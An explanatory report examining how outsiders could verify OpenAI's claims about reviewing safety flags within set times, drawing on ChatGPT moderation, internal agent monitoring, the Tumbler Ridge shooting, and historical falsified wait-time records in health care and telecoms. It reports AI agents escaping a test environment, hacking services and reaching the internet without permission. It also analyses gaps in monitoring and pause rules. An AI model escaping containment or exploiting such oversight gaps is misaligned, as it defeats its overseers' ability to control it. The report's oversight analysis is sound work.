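# Verifying AI companies' claims about response times and human review

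## What do AI companies claim about response times and human review?

Companies that offer AI chatbots run software that looks for dangerous conversations, such as one in which a user seems to be planning an attack. Some also use software to monitor their own AI models, during training and while the models do work for staff, because a model that can execute code and reach a network can cause harm that no user asked for. When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a flag, a record that marks a conversation or a model's action as possibly dangerous. Users and employees can create flags too. A flag can prevent harm only if a person or other software reviews it, decides what it means and acts, and its value depends a good deal on how long that takes.

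AI companies publish claims about how quickly they respond to flags and whether humans review them, but outsiders can seldom check these claims because the flags, timestamps and reviewers are all inside the company. Such a claim might read "every flag is human-reviewed within an hour". This invented example combines two things that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published separately in 2026. In April, it said that trained people assess flagged conversations, but gave no deadline. In August, it gave deadlines in minutes, but these were for flags about its own models, and it told staff to act by a deadline only on the most serious of them.

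All the published wording discussed below is OpenAI's, so it doesn't show what Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or Character.AI promise about their own systems.

### How a flag travels

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT conversations about violence. Software first scans what users write and how they behave, using tools such as blocklists and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat"). Users can also start the same process by reporting someone else's content.

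The flag then waits for a reviewer. In most operations of this kind it joins a queue, and a person or an automated system triages the queue, sorting it so that urgent cases come first. The April post does not describe a queue, but it suggests one by saying that a flag can be "dismissed or deprioritized as low risk or non-violative". Dismissing a flag closes it, while deprioritizing it presumably leaves it open but lower in the queue. A company counting its reviewed flags would have to decide whether to include the deprioritized ones.

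A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. The reviewer can find that the user broke the rules, pass the case up for closer review, or take no action. If the offence is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account and looks for others belonging to the same person. A few cases go on to a deeper investigation, where staff rate the risk against structured criteria, sometimes with help from mental health and behavioral experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

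Some actions happen before a person has reviewed the conversation. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings. Even when a chat is ended quickly, a person may read it only later, or not at all.

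The process for a company's own models is shorter and doesn't end with contacting police or a parent. Monitoring software flags something a model did and alerts staff. The model might be a coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, or a model still in training. Staff work out whether the flag is real, and they pause or stop the work if it is or if they can't tell. The model may keep running at machine speed while they deliberate, so a half-hour delay could matter more here than in many conversations.

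The two settings also differ in volume. In March 2026 OpenAI described five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, covering tens of millions of trajectories (full records of one agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, IT Brief UK reported, and none set off the highest level. Many of the 1,000 were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The moderate alerts went to the company's safety oversight and security teams for review. That comes to roughly seven a day, which a small team could plausibly read in full. A promise that is easy to keep for coding agents may be very hard to keep for ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users.

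Human review here means that a person examines the flagged material and makes a decision that could have gone either way. An employee who taps "acknowledge" on a phone has not yet reviewed anything. The assessment in OpenAI's April post would qualify, as the company describes it, because the reviewer reads the context and chooses among several outcomes.

A response time is the time between two events, and the figure is meaningless unless both are named. Suppose a user types a threat at 2:00 in the afternoon. Software flags it at 2:05, a reviewer opens the case at 2:50 and decides on a ban at 3:10, and an investigator contacts the police at 5:30. The reviewer opens the case 45 minutes after the flag and decides 65 minutes after it, so the company meets a one-hour standard for starting a review but misses the same standard for reaching a decision. The police hear about the threat three and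 a half hours after the user typed it.

### What OpenAI says about violent conversations

OpenAI's April post gives no time limit for human review. According to the post, any account or conversation that the system flags "is assessed in context by trained personnel". The post mentions speed only for the step after review, when OpenAI has determined that someone committed a bannable offence and "we aim to immediately revoke access". In the case of a planned shooting, reaching that decision is likely to take much longer than revoking access.

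OpenAI's standing policy page, *Transparency & content moderation*, makes a weaker commitment to human review than the April post. The page, last updated on 4 May 2026, says "Our team may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions", whereas the post says "is assessed". This doesn't show that OpenAI weakened its commitment within a week, because the date only shows when the page was last edited, and the sentence could be much older. The post is also only about violence, while the page covers every kind of violation. But if a journalist found a flagged conversation that nobody had read, it would appear to contradict the post and not the page.

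The same policy page covers reports from users and other outside notices, which OpenAI aims to review "as quickly as possible". That phrase sets no time limit, so a review after three weeks would satisfy it if the team was too busy to do it sooner.

OpenAI's announcement of 30 October gave no figure for response times. It disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the announcement does not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, compare the total with an earlier quarter, give the number of conversations the cases came from, or list the metrics that the coming reports will contain. OpenAI says it will "share meaningful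 findings about how we identify, review, and respond" to harmful content, but it will decide whether those findings include response times.

OpenAI's supporting example is also hard to match to the number. To show that the referrals help to disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a news report about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. According to that report, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, and his lawyer denies his guilt. If those dates are right, he was arrested around 20 June, in the second quarter, and the referral came before that, so the case apparently isn't one of the 200. This may just be loose drafting. But the accusation concerns conversations spread over two months, and Rijo's summary of the case doesn't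 show how quickly anyone responded, because it dates neither the first flag nor the referral.

### What OpenAI says about its own models

The limits in minutes come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post published on 18 August. A month earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and published new monitoring rules, two of which set time limits.

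OpenAI aims "to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity is surfaced" by its monitoring system. The 30 minutes run from when the system surfaces the activity, which may be some time after the model acted, to when the alert goes out, whether or not anyone has read it.

The other is a rule for pausing work, and it applies only to alerts of the highest priority, which the system generates when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Such an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who "are expected to pause the activity" unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false alarm. This is stronger, at least on paper, than a plain review deadline, which lets the model carry on if the reviewer is late. Here the teams pause the activity if they are in doubt, and should also do so if they haven't finished the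 review, but this depends on someone being there to pause it, which is a real limitation. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that on 20 September staff acknowledged an alert after three minutes but ended the training run about two and a half hours after the alert.

The news article *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) states these limits more firmly than OpenAI did. Forlini wrote that the new tools "are designed to" alert staff within 30 minutes, and that staff who cannot rule out a real problem within 30 more must immediately pause the run. This account leaves out OpenAI's word "aim" and the restriction to highest-priority alerts. A reader would reasonably believe that every alert leads to a pause or an all-clear within half an hour, which OpenAI did not say.

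The rules also cover only part of OpenAI's work. They apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations, when these involve tools and the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use with tools. OpenAI says that before August it did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing is now monitored. A claim about how quickly "every flag" is reviewed doesn't cover unmonitored work, because that work produces no automatic flags.

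In November, OpenAI published a figure in seconds. *Control Room*, a page about the company's central system for stopping models on its research computers, states that output halts "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". This is the most exact of the published figures, but it covers the shortest part of the response process. It excludes the time spent detecting a problem, raising an alert and debating whether the alert is real.

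The three figures add up to about an hour. A serious flag could wait 30 minutes for its alert, another 30 minutes for the teams to reach a view, and 35 seconds for the output to stop, all within the published limits. OpenAI may well send its highest-priority alerts much faster than the general target requires, but it doesn't say so in the August post. It also doesn't say exactly when the teams' 30 minutes begin, though the natural reading is that they start when the teams are paged.

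### Aims, commitments and measured results

These statements can be shown to be false in different ways. An aim describes what a company is trying to do, so missing it does not make the statement false. A commitment describes what the company will do or always does, so one clear exception breaks it. A measured result describes what happened in a given set of cases over a given period, and is false if the count or the timing is wrong.

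Most of OpenAI's time limits are aims, and the company generally calls them that. The pause rule is closer to a commitment, but "are expected to" describes an instruction to staff, which they may not follow. The April sentence on human assessment is also worded as a commitment, since it describes what happens to every flagged conversation, but it gives no time limit. The 35-second figure could be a worst case that engineers observed, a typical value or a design limit, and the wording fits all three.

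The clear measured results are counts of 1,000 moderate alerts in five months and more than 200 police referrals in a quarter. IT Brief UK also reports OpenAI's finding that its monitor caught every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is useful evidence about detection, but only for the kinds of problems employees notice. None of these results is a response time. If a company reported a measured response time, such as "in October, reviewers decided 97% of flags within 60 minutes", a checker would know which records to ask for.

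| Statement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Kind | Could an outsider time it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April: people assess flagged conversations | Not stated | Not stated | Commitment without a time | No |
| OpenAI, April: access ends "immediately" | Finding of a bannable offence | Loss of access | Aim | Only the end is visible |
| OpenAI, May: review of user reports | Receipt of the report, by implication | Review | Aim without a limit | Only the start is visible |
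| OpenAI, August: alert within 30 minutes | Monitoring system surfaces the activity | Alert goes out | Aim | No |
| OpenAI, August: pause after 30 minutes of doubt | Page to the teams, by implication | Pause | Commitment, as an instruction to staff | No |
| OpenAI, November: halt within 35 seconds | Decision to intervene | Output halts | Stated performance | No, unless allowed to watch a drill |

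The public cannot see both the start and end times for any row in the table. A user who reports a violation knows when they submitted the report. The policy page says that OpenAI will tell the reporter about any enforcement action "as appropriate", so the user may get a reply, but a reviewer can read and reject the report without the user seeing any sign of it. A banned user knows when the account stopped working but cannot find out when a reviewer decided on the ban. Police referrals are a partial exception, because the receiving agency has its own record of the date. An investigator could in principle compare that record with the company's if the company named the agencies.

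An outsider can test the whole parental alert process by holding both the teenager's account and the parent's, sending messages from the first and waiting for alerts on the second. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts.

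That is a bad result for a product launched in August with a promise to notify parents about dangerous chats, but it is less informative about review. The software may have missed the messages, a reviewer may have read them and judged that the distress was not acute, or the flags may have been sitting unread in a queue. OpenAI's April wording, that parents "may be notified" in rare cases, is compatible with all three. When an alert does arrive, the tester can time the interval from the teenager's message to the parent's phone, which includes the detection and waiting time that most of OpenAI's published figures leave out.

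## What must be true for "every flag is reviewed within an hour" to hold?

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an adult version of its parental alerts. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that sends a short message to a friend or relative if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Trained people review each case before a message goes out, and OpenAI writes that "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour".

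That is close to the claim that every flag is human-reviewed within an hour, but it is only an aim and leaves most of the details open. To test it, a checker would have to know which flags it covers, who or what reviews them, when timing starts and stops, which period the figure describes, and whether the hour is an average, a limit for most flags or a limit for all. Depending on these details, a company can give very different but accurate figures for the same morning's work.

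### Which flags count, and who reviews them

A claim's population is the set of cases it covers. OpenAI's sentence about Trusted Contact covers notifications, not flags. No notification goes out if a reviewer dismisses a flag or if nobody reads it. So OpenAI's related statement that "every notification undergoes trained human review before it is sent" would remain true even if half the flags sat unread in a queue. OpenAI may mean every notification that its software proposes, which would be a much better population, but it doesn't say so.

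Companies can have good reasons to leave some flags out of the count. If forty people report the same message, one decision can settle all forty reports, and counting each one would pad the total with easy cases. Leaving out flags that a reviewer passed to a specialist is harder to defend, because those are likely to be the slowest and most dangerous. At a minimum, a checker needs to know how many flags each exclusion removed.

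The reviewer may also be a program. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents "reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion", according to IT Brief UK, but the monitor runs on one of OpenAI's own models, and people see only the cases it marks as suspicious. OpenAI could truthfully say it reviews these sessions within half an hour, even though no person looks at most of them. Adding "human" to the claim would rule that out.

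### When the clock starts and stops

The clock for that monitor starts when a session ends. Suppose an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a six-hour session, and the monitor reviews the session half an hour after it ends. The review counts as on time, even though it comes 6 hours and 20 minutes after the harm.

OpenAI's August target is an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern, but it is unclear when the 30 minutes start. OpenAI describes a system with several stages, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. A concern could count as surfaced when a detector first reacts or when the last investigator finishes, and those moments could be far apart if the investigators have a backlog.

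For a conversation, the clock could start when the user sends the message, when software creates the flag, when the flag reaches the human queue or when a reviewer takes it on. A later start makes the reported review time shorter. Only a clock that starts with the message includes the time taken to detect a problem, though this is a little unfair to reviewers, who can't begin until the flag exists. Starting at the flag's creation is a reasonable compromise if the company reports the detection delay separately.

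Trusted Contact lets outsiders roughly time a review, but only when the reviewers decide to message the contact. When the software detects a serious concern, the user sees a notice that ChatGPT may notify the contact, and the contact's phone later shows when the message arrived. The user and the contact could then compare the two times.

The clock can stop when someone acknowledges a flag, opens it, passes it to a colleague, decides on it or carries out the decision. Some clocks also pause, for example outside office hours. If office hours are 9 to 6 on weekdays, a flag created at 5:50 on Friday afternoon and decided at 9:10 on Monday morning is recorded as taking 20 minutes, although it waited more than 63 hours. Rules like these have led to abuse in other industries.

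### Ten flags and several answers

Suppose that ten flags come in one morning and that a person eventually decides all of them.

| Flag | Created | Opened | Decided | Minutes to opening | Minutes to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | 9:02 | 9:05 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:35 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 9:20 | 9:25 | 9:32 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 9:30 | 10:25 | 13:30 | 55 | 240 |
| 5 | 9:45 | 9:50 | 10:05 | 5 | 20 |
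| 6 | 10:00 | 10:30 | 10:50 | 30 | 50 |
| 7 | 10:05 | 10:08 | 10:13 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 10:15 | 10:45 | 12:25 | 30 | 130 |
| 9 | 10:30 | 10:50 | 11:05 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 | 10:40 | 10:45 | 10:55 | 5 | 15 |

The mean time from flag to decision is 54 minutes, so the company can say it reviews flags in under an hour on average. But the 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten flags had a decision, is 130 minutes, and the maximum is 240 minutes. Two of the ten flags took more than an hour, so the claim that every flag is reviewed within an hour is false.

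If the clock stops when a reviewer opens the flag, the "every flag" claim is true of the same data, because the longest wait was 55 minutes. Counting escalation as a decision can also make the claim true. Suppose the reviewer who opened flag 4 sent it to a specialist at 10:28, 58 minutes after its creation, and the reviewer of flag 8 did the same at 10:50. Both flags would then meet the limit. This rule has some merit, since both reviewers read the material and could have dismissed the flags. But the user behind flag 4 could continue for another three hours before anyone settled the case.

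The figures get worse if the clock starts when a message is sent rather than when it is flagged. If the software took 15 minutes to flag each message, the mean rises to 69 minutes and flag 6 also misses the one-hour limit.

The mean review time can hide dangerous delays because a few quick dismissals can offset a very long wait. A percentile doesn't have that problem, but it doesn't limit how late the remaining reviews can be. If a company receives 3,000 flags in a month and decides 99% of them within an hour, 30 are late. Those 30 could be a few minutes late, or they could all have arrived on one night when nobody was on duty. A one-hour maximum rules this out, but a single late flag breaks it, so a company that handles a great many flags and says "every" probably doesn't mean it literally.

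### Flags that are still waiting

Suppose the company calculates its figures at noon on the same day. Reviewers have decided eight flags, all within 50 minutes, but flags 4 and 8, the two worst cases, are still open. If the company counts only the decided flags, the mean falls to 21 minutes because those two are left out, and the company can report that it met the one-hour limit 100% of the time.

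| Minutes from flag to decision | All ten, once finished | At noon, decided flags only | At noon, open flags included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54 | 21 | At least 42.5 |
| 90th percentile | 130 | 50 | At least 105 |
| Maximum | 240 | 50 | At least 150 |
| Share decided within an hour | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Counting the open flags corrects most of this. At noon, flag 4 has waited 150 minutes and flag 8 has waited 105, so both have already missed the hour. The share decided within the hour is therefore 80%, the same as when all ten are finished. The mean is harder to correct, because using the waits so far gives 42.5 minutes, which is too low when both flags will wait longer. That is a good reason to report the share decided within the hour as well as, or instead of, the mean.

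A flag created at 11:40 and still unreviewed at noon has not yet met or missed the one-hour limit. The checker can avoid this problem by waiting until every flag in the period is at least an hour old.

The same distortion can last indefinitely if a company groups flags by the month it decided them. A flag that nobody decides then never appears in the figures, whereas grouping by month of creation would include it. This could matter for the flags that OpenAI deprioritizes.

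### A quick acknowledgement and a slow stop

Even a complete and accurate record of review times doesn't show that anyone acted in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training gained access to the internet without permission. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that this was the first such case OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its new monitoring rules in August.

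According to Stan, an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with the outside, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff had to end it manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI did well against the first part of its August target, since the alert took 12 minutes even measured from the agent's own action. But it appears to have missed the pause rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is false. An agent reaching the internet from a closed environment seems to qualify as highest priority, and this alert was not false. If it does qualify, the run should have stopped within about half an hour of the alert, but it went on for roughly two hours longer.

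A company that stopped its clock when the alert was acknowledged would record a response time of three minutes. The timeline doesn't show when staff concluded that the alert was real, so the delay could have come from making that decision or from carrying out the stop. Staff may even have believed for a while that the automatic stop had worked. OpenAI has since said that Control Room, its central stopping system, is built to halt models' output even if Control Room itself goes down. That should help if the delay came from carrying out the stop, but it would do little if staff spent two hours deliberating, because Control Room's 35-second figure doesn't include deliberation.

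Stopping a request quickly also doesn't undo the model's earlier actions, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers who build on its models. The guide warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring identifies a concern.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had banned it without telling the police, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

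Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from McGill University, write that the software flagged the conversations several times that June and that OpenAI employees debated whether to go to the police. The company's leaders decided that the case fell below their threshold. OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026).

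These accounts give only the month of the review, so they don't show whether it happened within an hour of any flag. Even if it did, the outcome would have been the same. Under a claim about review times, a prompt decision counts as a success whether or not it was right. The ban also had limited effect because the shooter opened a second account, as BetaKit reported in *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

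The main change OpenAI described afterwards was to its criteria for contacting the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister in late February, OpenAI wrote that it had made the criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. It also wrote that, under the new criteria, it would refer the account banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today. No one can know whether a referral in June would have prevented a shooting the following February, but the criteria clearly mattered more in this case than the speed of review.

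*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the police. After a reassessment like this, some flags will have two decisions, made months apart. Response times should be measured to the first decision, but a company could usefully publish how many decisions it later reversed.

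How much OpenAI has changed is in dispute. British Columbia is suing the company in California, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents related to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Those documents might show when reviewers first read the flags and how long they took to decide.

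### A version that a checker could test

A company that wants outsiders to test its claim could replace "every flag is human-reviewed within an hour" with a service level, a stated standard of performance, and report its results against it. The standard needs a percentile, so that one mishap doesn't make the whole claim false, and a maximum, so that the remaining flags can't wait forever. It also needs a separate limit for action. With invented numbers, the claim might read:

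> From 1 to 31 October 2026 (UTC), our software, users and employees created 12,400 flags for possible violence or self-harm on ChatGPT. For each flag, a trained person examined the conversation and decided whether to dismiss the flag, restrict the account or notify someone outside the company. They decided within 60 minutes of the flag's creation for at least 99% of flags, and within three hours for all of them. The clock runs day and night. Acknowledging a flag, opening it or passing it to a colleague does not stop the clock. We exclude no flags, and a flag without a decision counts as late once its time limit has passed. We carried out every decision to restrict an account or notify someone within 15 minutes of making it.

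A checker could disprove this claim by finding 125 flags that were not decided within an hour, one flag that waited more than three hours for a decision, or one October flag the company left out of the 12,400. A ban that took 20 minutes to carry out would also disprove it. The ten flags in the example would fail both review limits, since reviewers decided only 80% of them within an hour and flag 4 took four hours.

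## Where have self-reported response times proved false?

A company reporting monthly against a standard like this one would be timing its own work, so it could publish wrong results without outsiders noticing. Other organisations have done so, in some cases for years. The best-documented examples come from health care and telecoms, where investigators eventually obtained the underlying records.

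### Moving the clock

In 2013 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, had a goal of giving patients an appointment within 14 days. Sharon Helman, the director of its Phoenix health system, reported that 86% of primary care patients were getting an appointment within seven days of the date they wanted, and half of new patients within 14 days. Investigators sampled the appointments behind both figures and searched the medical records for the earliest sign that each patient wanted care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) put the true shares at about 59% and 16%. These estimates are still too high, because the samples left out patients who were still waiting.

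The first figure was wrong mostly because of the "desired date", the day an established patient wanted to be seen. The VA counted the wait from that date. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors, 30 told investigators that they chose it by looking at what was available. A scheduler would find an opening, ask the patient whether it was acceptable, leave the booking program, then go back in and enter the opening's date as the desired date, which made the recorded wait zero. In the 2013 financial year, 66% of established patients' primary care appointments in Phoenix had a recorded wait of zero days.

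Eleven staff said they had gone back and "fixed" appointments with waits of more than 14 days, or that supervisors had told them to. Fixing an appointment meant rebooking the patient into the same slot with a later desired date, which shortened the recorded wait but didn't change when the patient came in.

BT, the British telecoms company, extended deadlines retroactively. Its Openreach division had to install high-speed business lines within 30 working days of processing an order. If it was late, it owed the telecoms provider that had placed the order a month's rental for each day of delay, up to 60 days. A contract rule called Deemed Consent let BT extend the deadline in certain circumstances by treating the customer as having agreed to a later date. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its *Confirmation Decision under Section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) that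 Openreach systematically applied the rule after the fact in 2013 and 2014, even to orders it had already completed, which cut the compensation it owed. Ofcom also found evidence that senior managers did this deliberately and that Openreach's executive team knew.

This kind of manipulation is hard to spot because the completion dates can all be accurate. Checking that each line went live on the recorded day would not have revealed it.

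### Keeping a second list

Phoenix's figure for new patients was wrong for a different reason. The VA counted a new patient's wait from when a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the official electronic waiting list, so any earlier wait went unrecorded. Investigators asked 55 staff, and 28 said they had printed out patients' details or received such printouts. Some kept the printouts in their desks for days or weeks before booking anything. One veteran enrolled on 3 April 2014 and joined the official list on 6 May, so the VA's data missed his first month of waiting.

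In April 2014, about 1,400 people were on the official waiting list. Investigators found more than 3,500 others waiting for an appointment, most of them on unofficial lists. Staff had destroyed many of the older printouts because they contained personal information, so investigators could not tell who had been on them or how long those people had waited.

Some of this was probably due to disorganisation. Only about three people had the regular job of moving new patients onto the official list, and staff didn't collect the printouts every day. But the effect on the figures was the same as if it had all been deliberate.

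In February 2014, Christopher Burke, the head of primary care, noticed a contradiction in the numbers. Half of new patients were supposedly getting an appointment within 14 days, but more than 1,000 people were on the waiting list, which staff were supposed to use only if they could not offer a new patient an appointment within 90 days. His best guess was that clerks were taking people off the list only to fill openings in the next month or so, which made each wait look short because timing began at the booking. When the clerks worked through the list faster, the share of new patients seen within 14 days fell from 50% to 35%.

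### Altering the records

By 2001, England's ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 the government also rated each service from zero to three stars, based heavily on this target, and the chief executive of a zero-star service could lose their job. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes what happened to the recorded times.

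The Commission for Health Improvement, which then inspected England's National Health Service (NHS), reported in 2003 that one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It analyzed data from every English service and found signs of such corrections in about a third of them. The number of responses should normally decline unevenly as times get longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes, but some services had a cluster at or just under eight minutes and far fewer just over.

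To measure the size of the break, the inspectors fitted a regression line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00, used it to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. In most cases where they judged the break significant, the recorded number was outside the 95% prediction interval. They also found an innocent pattern at one service, which had a spike at every whole minute because staff had rounded many of the times they entered by hand.

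Wiltshire's ambulance service, among the worst offenders in 2003, still altered response times after it was exposed. Auditors later found that its control room staff had changed nearly 600 category A times between April 2005 and July 2006. The service had changed leaders at least twice by then.

Serco, a private contractor, ran Cornwall's out-of-hours doctor service for the NHS. One target was to see urgent patients within two hours, and a monthly score of 95% or more counted as full compliance. Serco reported its own results to the local NHS body that paid for the service. According to the National Audit Office's *Memorandum on the provision of the out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013), two employees made 252 unjustified changes to the data between January and June 2012. They made 52 of these in the call-handling system, for example by changing the time a doctor reached a patient's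 house. Changing a time by a few seconds was sometimes enough to turn a failure into a pass.

The 252 changes affected only about 0.2% of 107,000 recorded interactions, but they inflated the compliance ratings for seven of the 152 measures that Serco reported. In January 2012 Serco reported that it saw 95.06% of 627 urgent patients on time, but the true figure was 94.58%. The difference of three patients lifted the rating from partial to full compliance. A very low error rate is therefore not very reassuring if the errors are concentrated where they change the result.

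### Leaving out the slow cases

The two Serco employees made the other 200 changes in the spreadsheets used for reporting. Most often, they blamed the patient for a missed target when the evidence contradicted this or didn't support it. Exempting targets missed because of the patient was reasonable in itself, since a doctor can arrive on time for a visit and find nobody at home.

The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, found that a Serco manager reviewed every call that had missed its target, in case the system had misclassified it, but did not review calls that had met theirs. This practice would inflate the score even if the manager were honest, because it corrects only the mistakes that hurt the company. The regulator looked at a small sample of calls and found two that Serco had wrongly counted as on time.

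An ambulance service could also remove a late call from the category A figures by deciding afterwards that it had been less urgent. Staff at many services alleged this, but the inspectors in 2003 found hard evidence at only one. In 2006 a Department of Health audit found that some services had regraded calls after the job was done. The share of emergency calls put in category A varied fivefold between services, which could reflect honest disagreement, grading chosen to improve the figures, or both. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule similarly covers only alerts of the highest priority, so a company with a rule like that could improve its record by giving fewer alerts that grade.

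### Meeting the target and missing its purpose

An organisation with accurate records can also meet a target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. Ambulance staff complained that reaching a patient in 8 minutes and 1 second and saving their life counted as a failure. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) found that the target had led services to send more vehicles than necessary to some calls and then stand down the surplus.

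In Phoenix, Helman set a "Wildly Important Goal" based on the third-next available appointment, the number of days until a doctor's third open slot. Health systems use this measure because the first two openings may be cancellations. But a doctor can improve it by leaving slots empty, and one scheduler told investigators that doctors and nurses had asked for appointments to be cancelled to free up slots. The average for new patients fell from 231 days in October 2012 to about 12 days in August 2013, when about 1,200 veterans were on the official waiting list. Burke later wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" after a doctor at another VA health system asked how Phoenix had cut its waits for new patients so sharply.

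### What could happen in a flag queue

All five methods would work on flags, though some would be easier to detect than others.

| Method | How it could look in a flag queue | What a checker might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the clock | The hour restarts when a flag changes hands | Many times near zero; several start times for one conversation |
| Keeping a second list | Software holds back suspicious chats until a reviewer is free | Long gaps between message and flag; review times look normal |
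| Altering records | Someone changes a 63-minute decision to 59 minutes | A cluster just under 60 minutes; conflicts with other systems' clocks |
| Leaving out slow cases | Late flags become "duplicates" or "low risk" | A higher rate of exclusions among late flags |
| Missing the purpose | Reviewers rush hard cases or neglect flags that are already late | Hasty dismissals near the limit; very long waits beyond it |

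The test that caught the ambulance services would be less conclusive here. A crew has limited control over whether it arrives ten seconds before or after the eight-minute mark, but a reviewer who sees a countdown can always pick the flag closest to its deadline. Honest reviewers who did this would also produce a cluster just under 60 minutes, while a careful cheat could avoid a cluster by entering 41 minutes instead of 59. To tell an honest cluster from a falsified one, a checker would need a separate record of times that the reviewers can't edit, such as when another system suspended the user's account. Serco's auditors did something similar when they compared the times in the call system with logs kept by the doctors' drivers.

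A second list is probably the hardest method to detect from published figures, and it could arise without intent to deceive, for example from a backlog in automated checks that run before the clock starts. One clue would be new flags rising and falling with the reviewers' shifts. If users chat just as much at 3 a.m. but the flags don't appear until 9 a.m., the flags are being delayed.

Burke's objection can be turned into a calculation using Little's law. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, the average number of cases waiting equals the number arriving per hour multiplied by the average wait in hours. The invented company in the previous section received 12,400 flags in October, or about 17 an hour. If its average wait is under an hour, fewer than 17 flags should be open on average. If an inspector checks at random times and finds an average of about 200 open, the average wait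 is about 12 hours, whatever the company has published. This exposes a company that leaves its open flags out of the average, but the inspector won't count flags that the company keeps somewhere else.

Exclusions are easy to detect as long as the excluded flags stay in the data. If a company labels 2% of its on-time flags as duplicates but 30% of its late ones, it needs to explain the difference.

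The last method arises partly from the target itself. Once a flag is 61 minutes old, a one-hour target gives reviewers no reason to hurry, and they can improve the score by taking a newer flag first. The invented standard's three-hour maximum reduces this incentive but doesn't prevent reviews done in name only.

### How the false figures came out

Insiders played a large part in exposing the false waiting times. The main complainants in Phoenix were Samuel Foote, a doctor who had retired from the health system, and Katherine Mitchell, who ran one of its clinics. A scheduler gave investigators about 200 printouts that a coworker had found in a drawer, and about 70 of the people on them had neither an appointment nor a place on the official list. After the story reached the national media, the inspector general received roughly 225 allegations about Phoenix and 445 about other VA facilities.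 Investigators opened cases at 93 sites and concluded that manipulation of waiting times was widespread.

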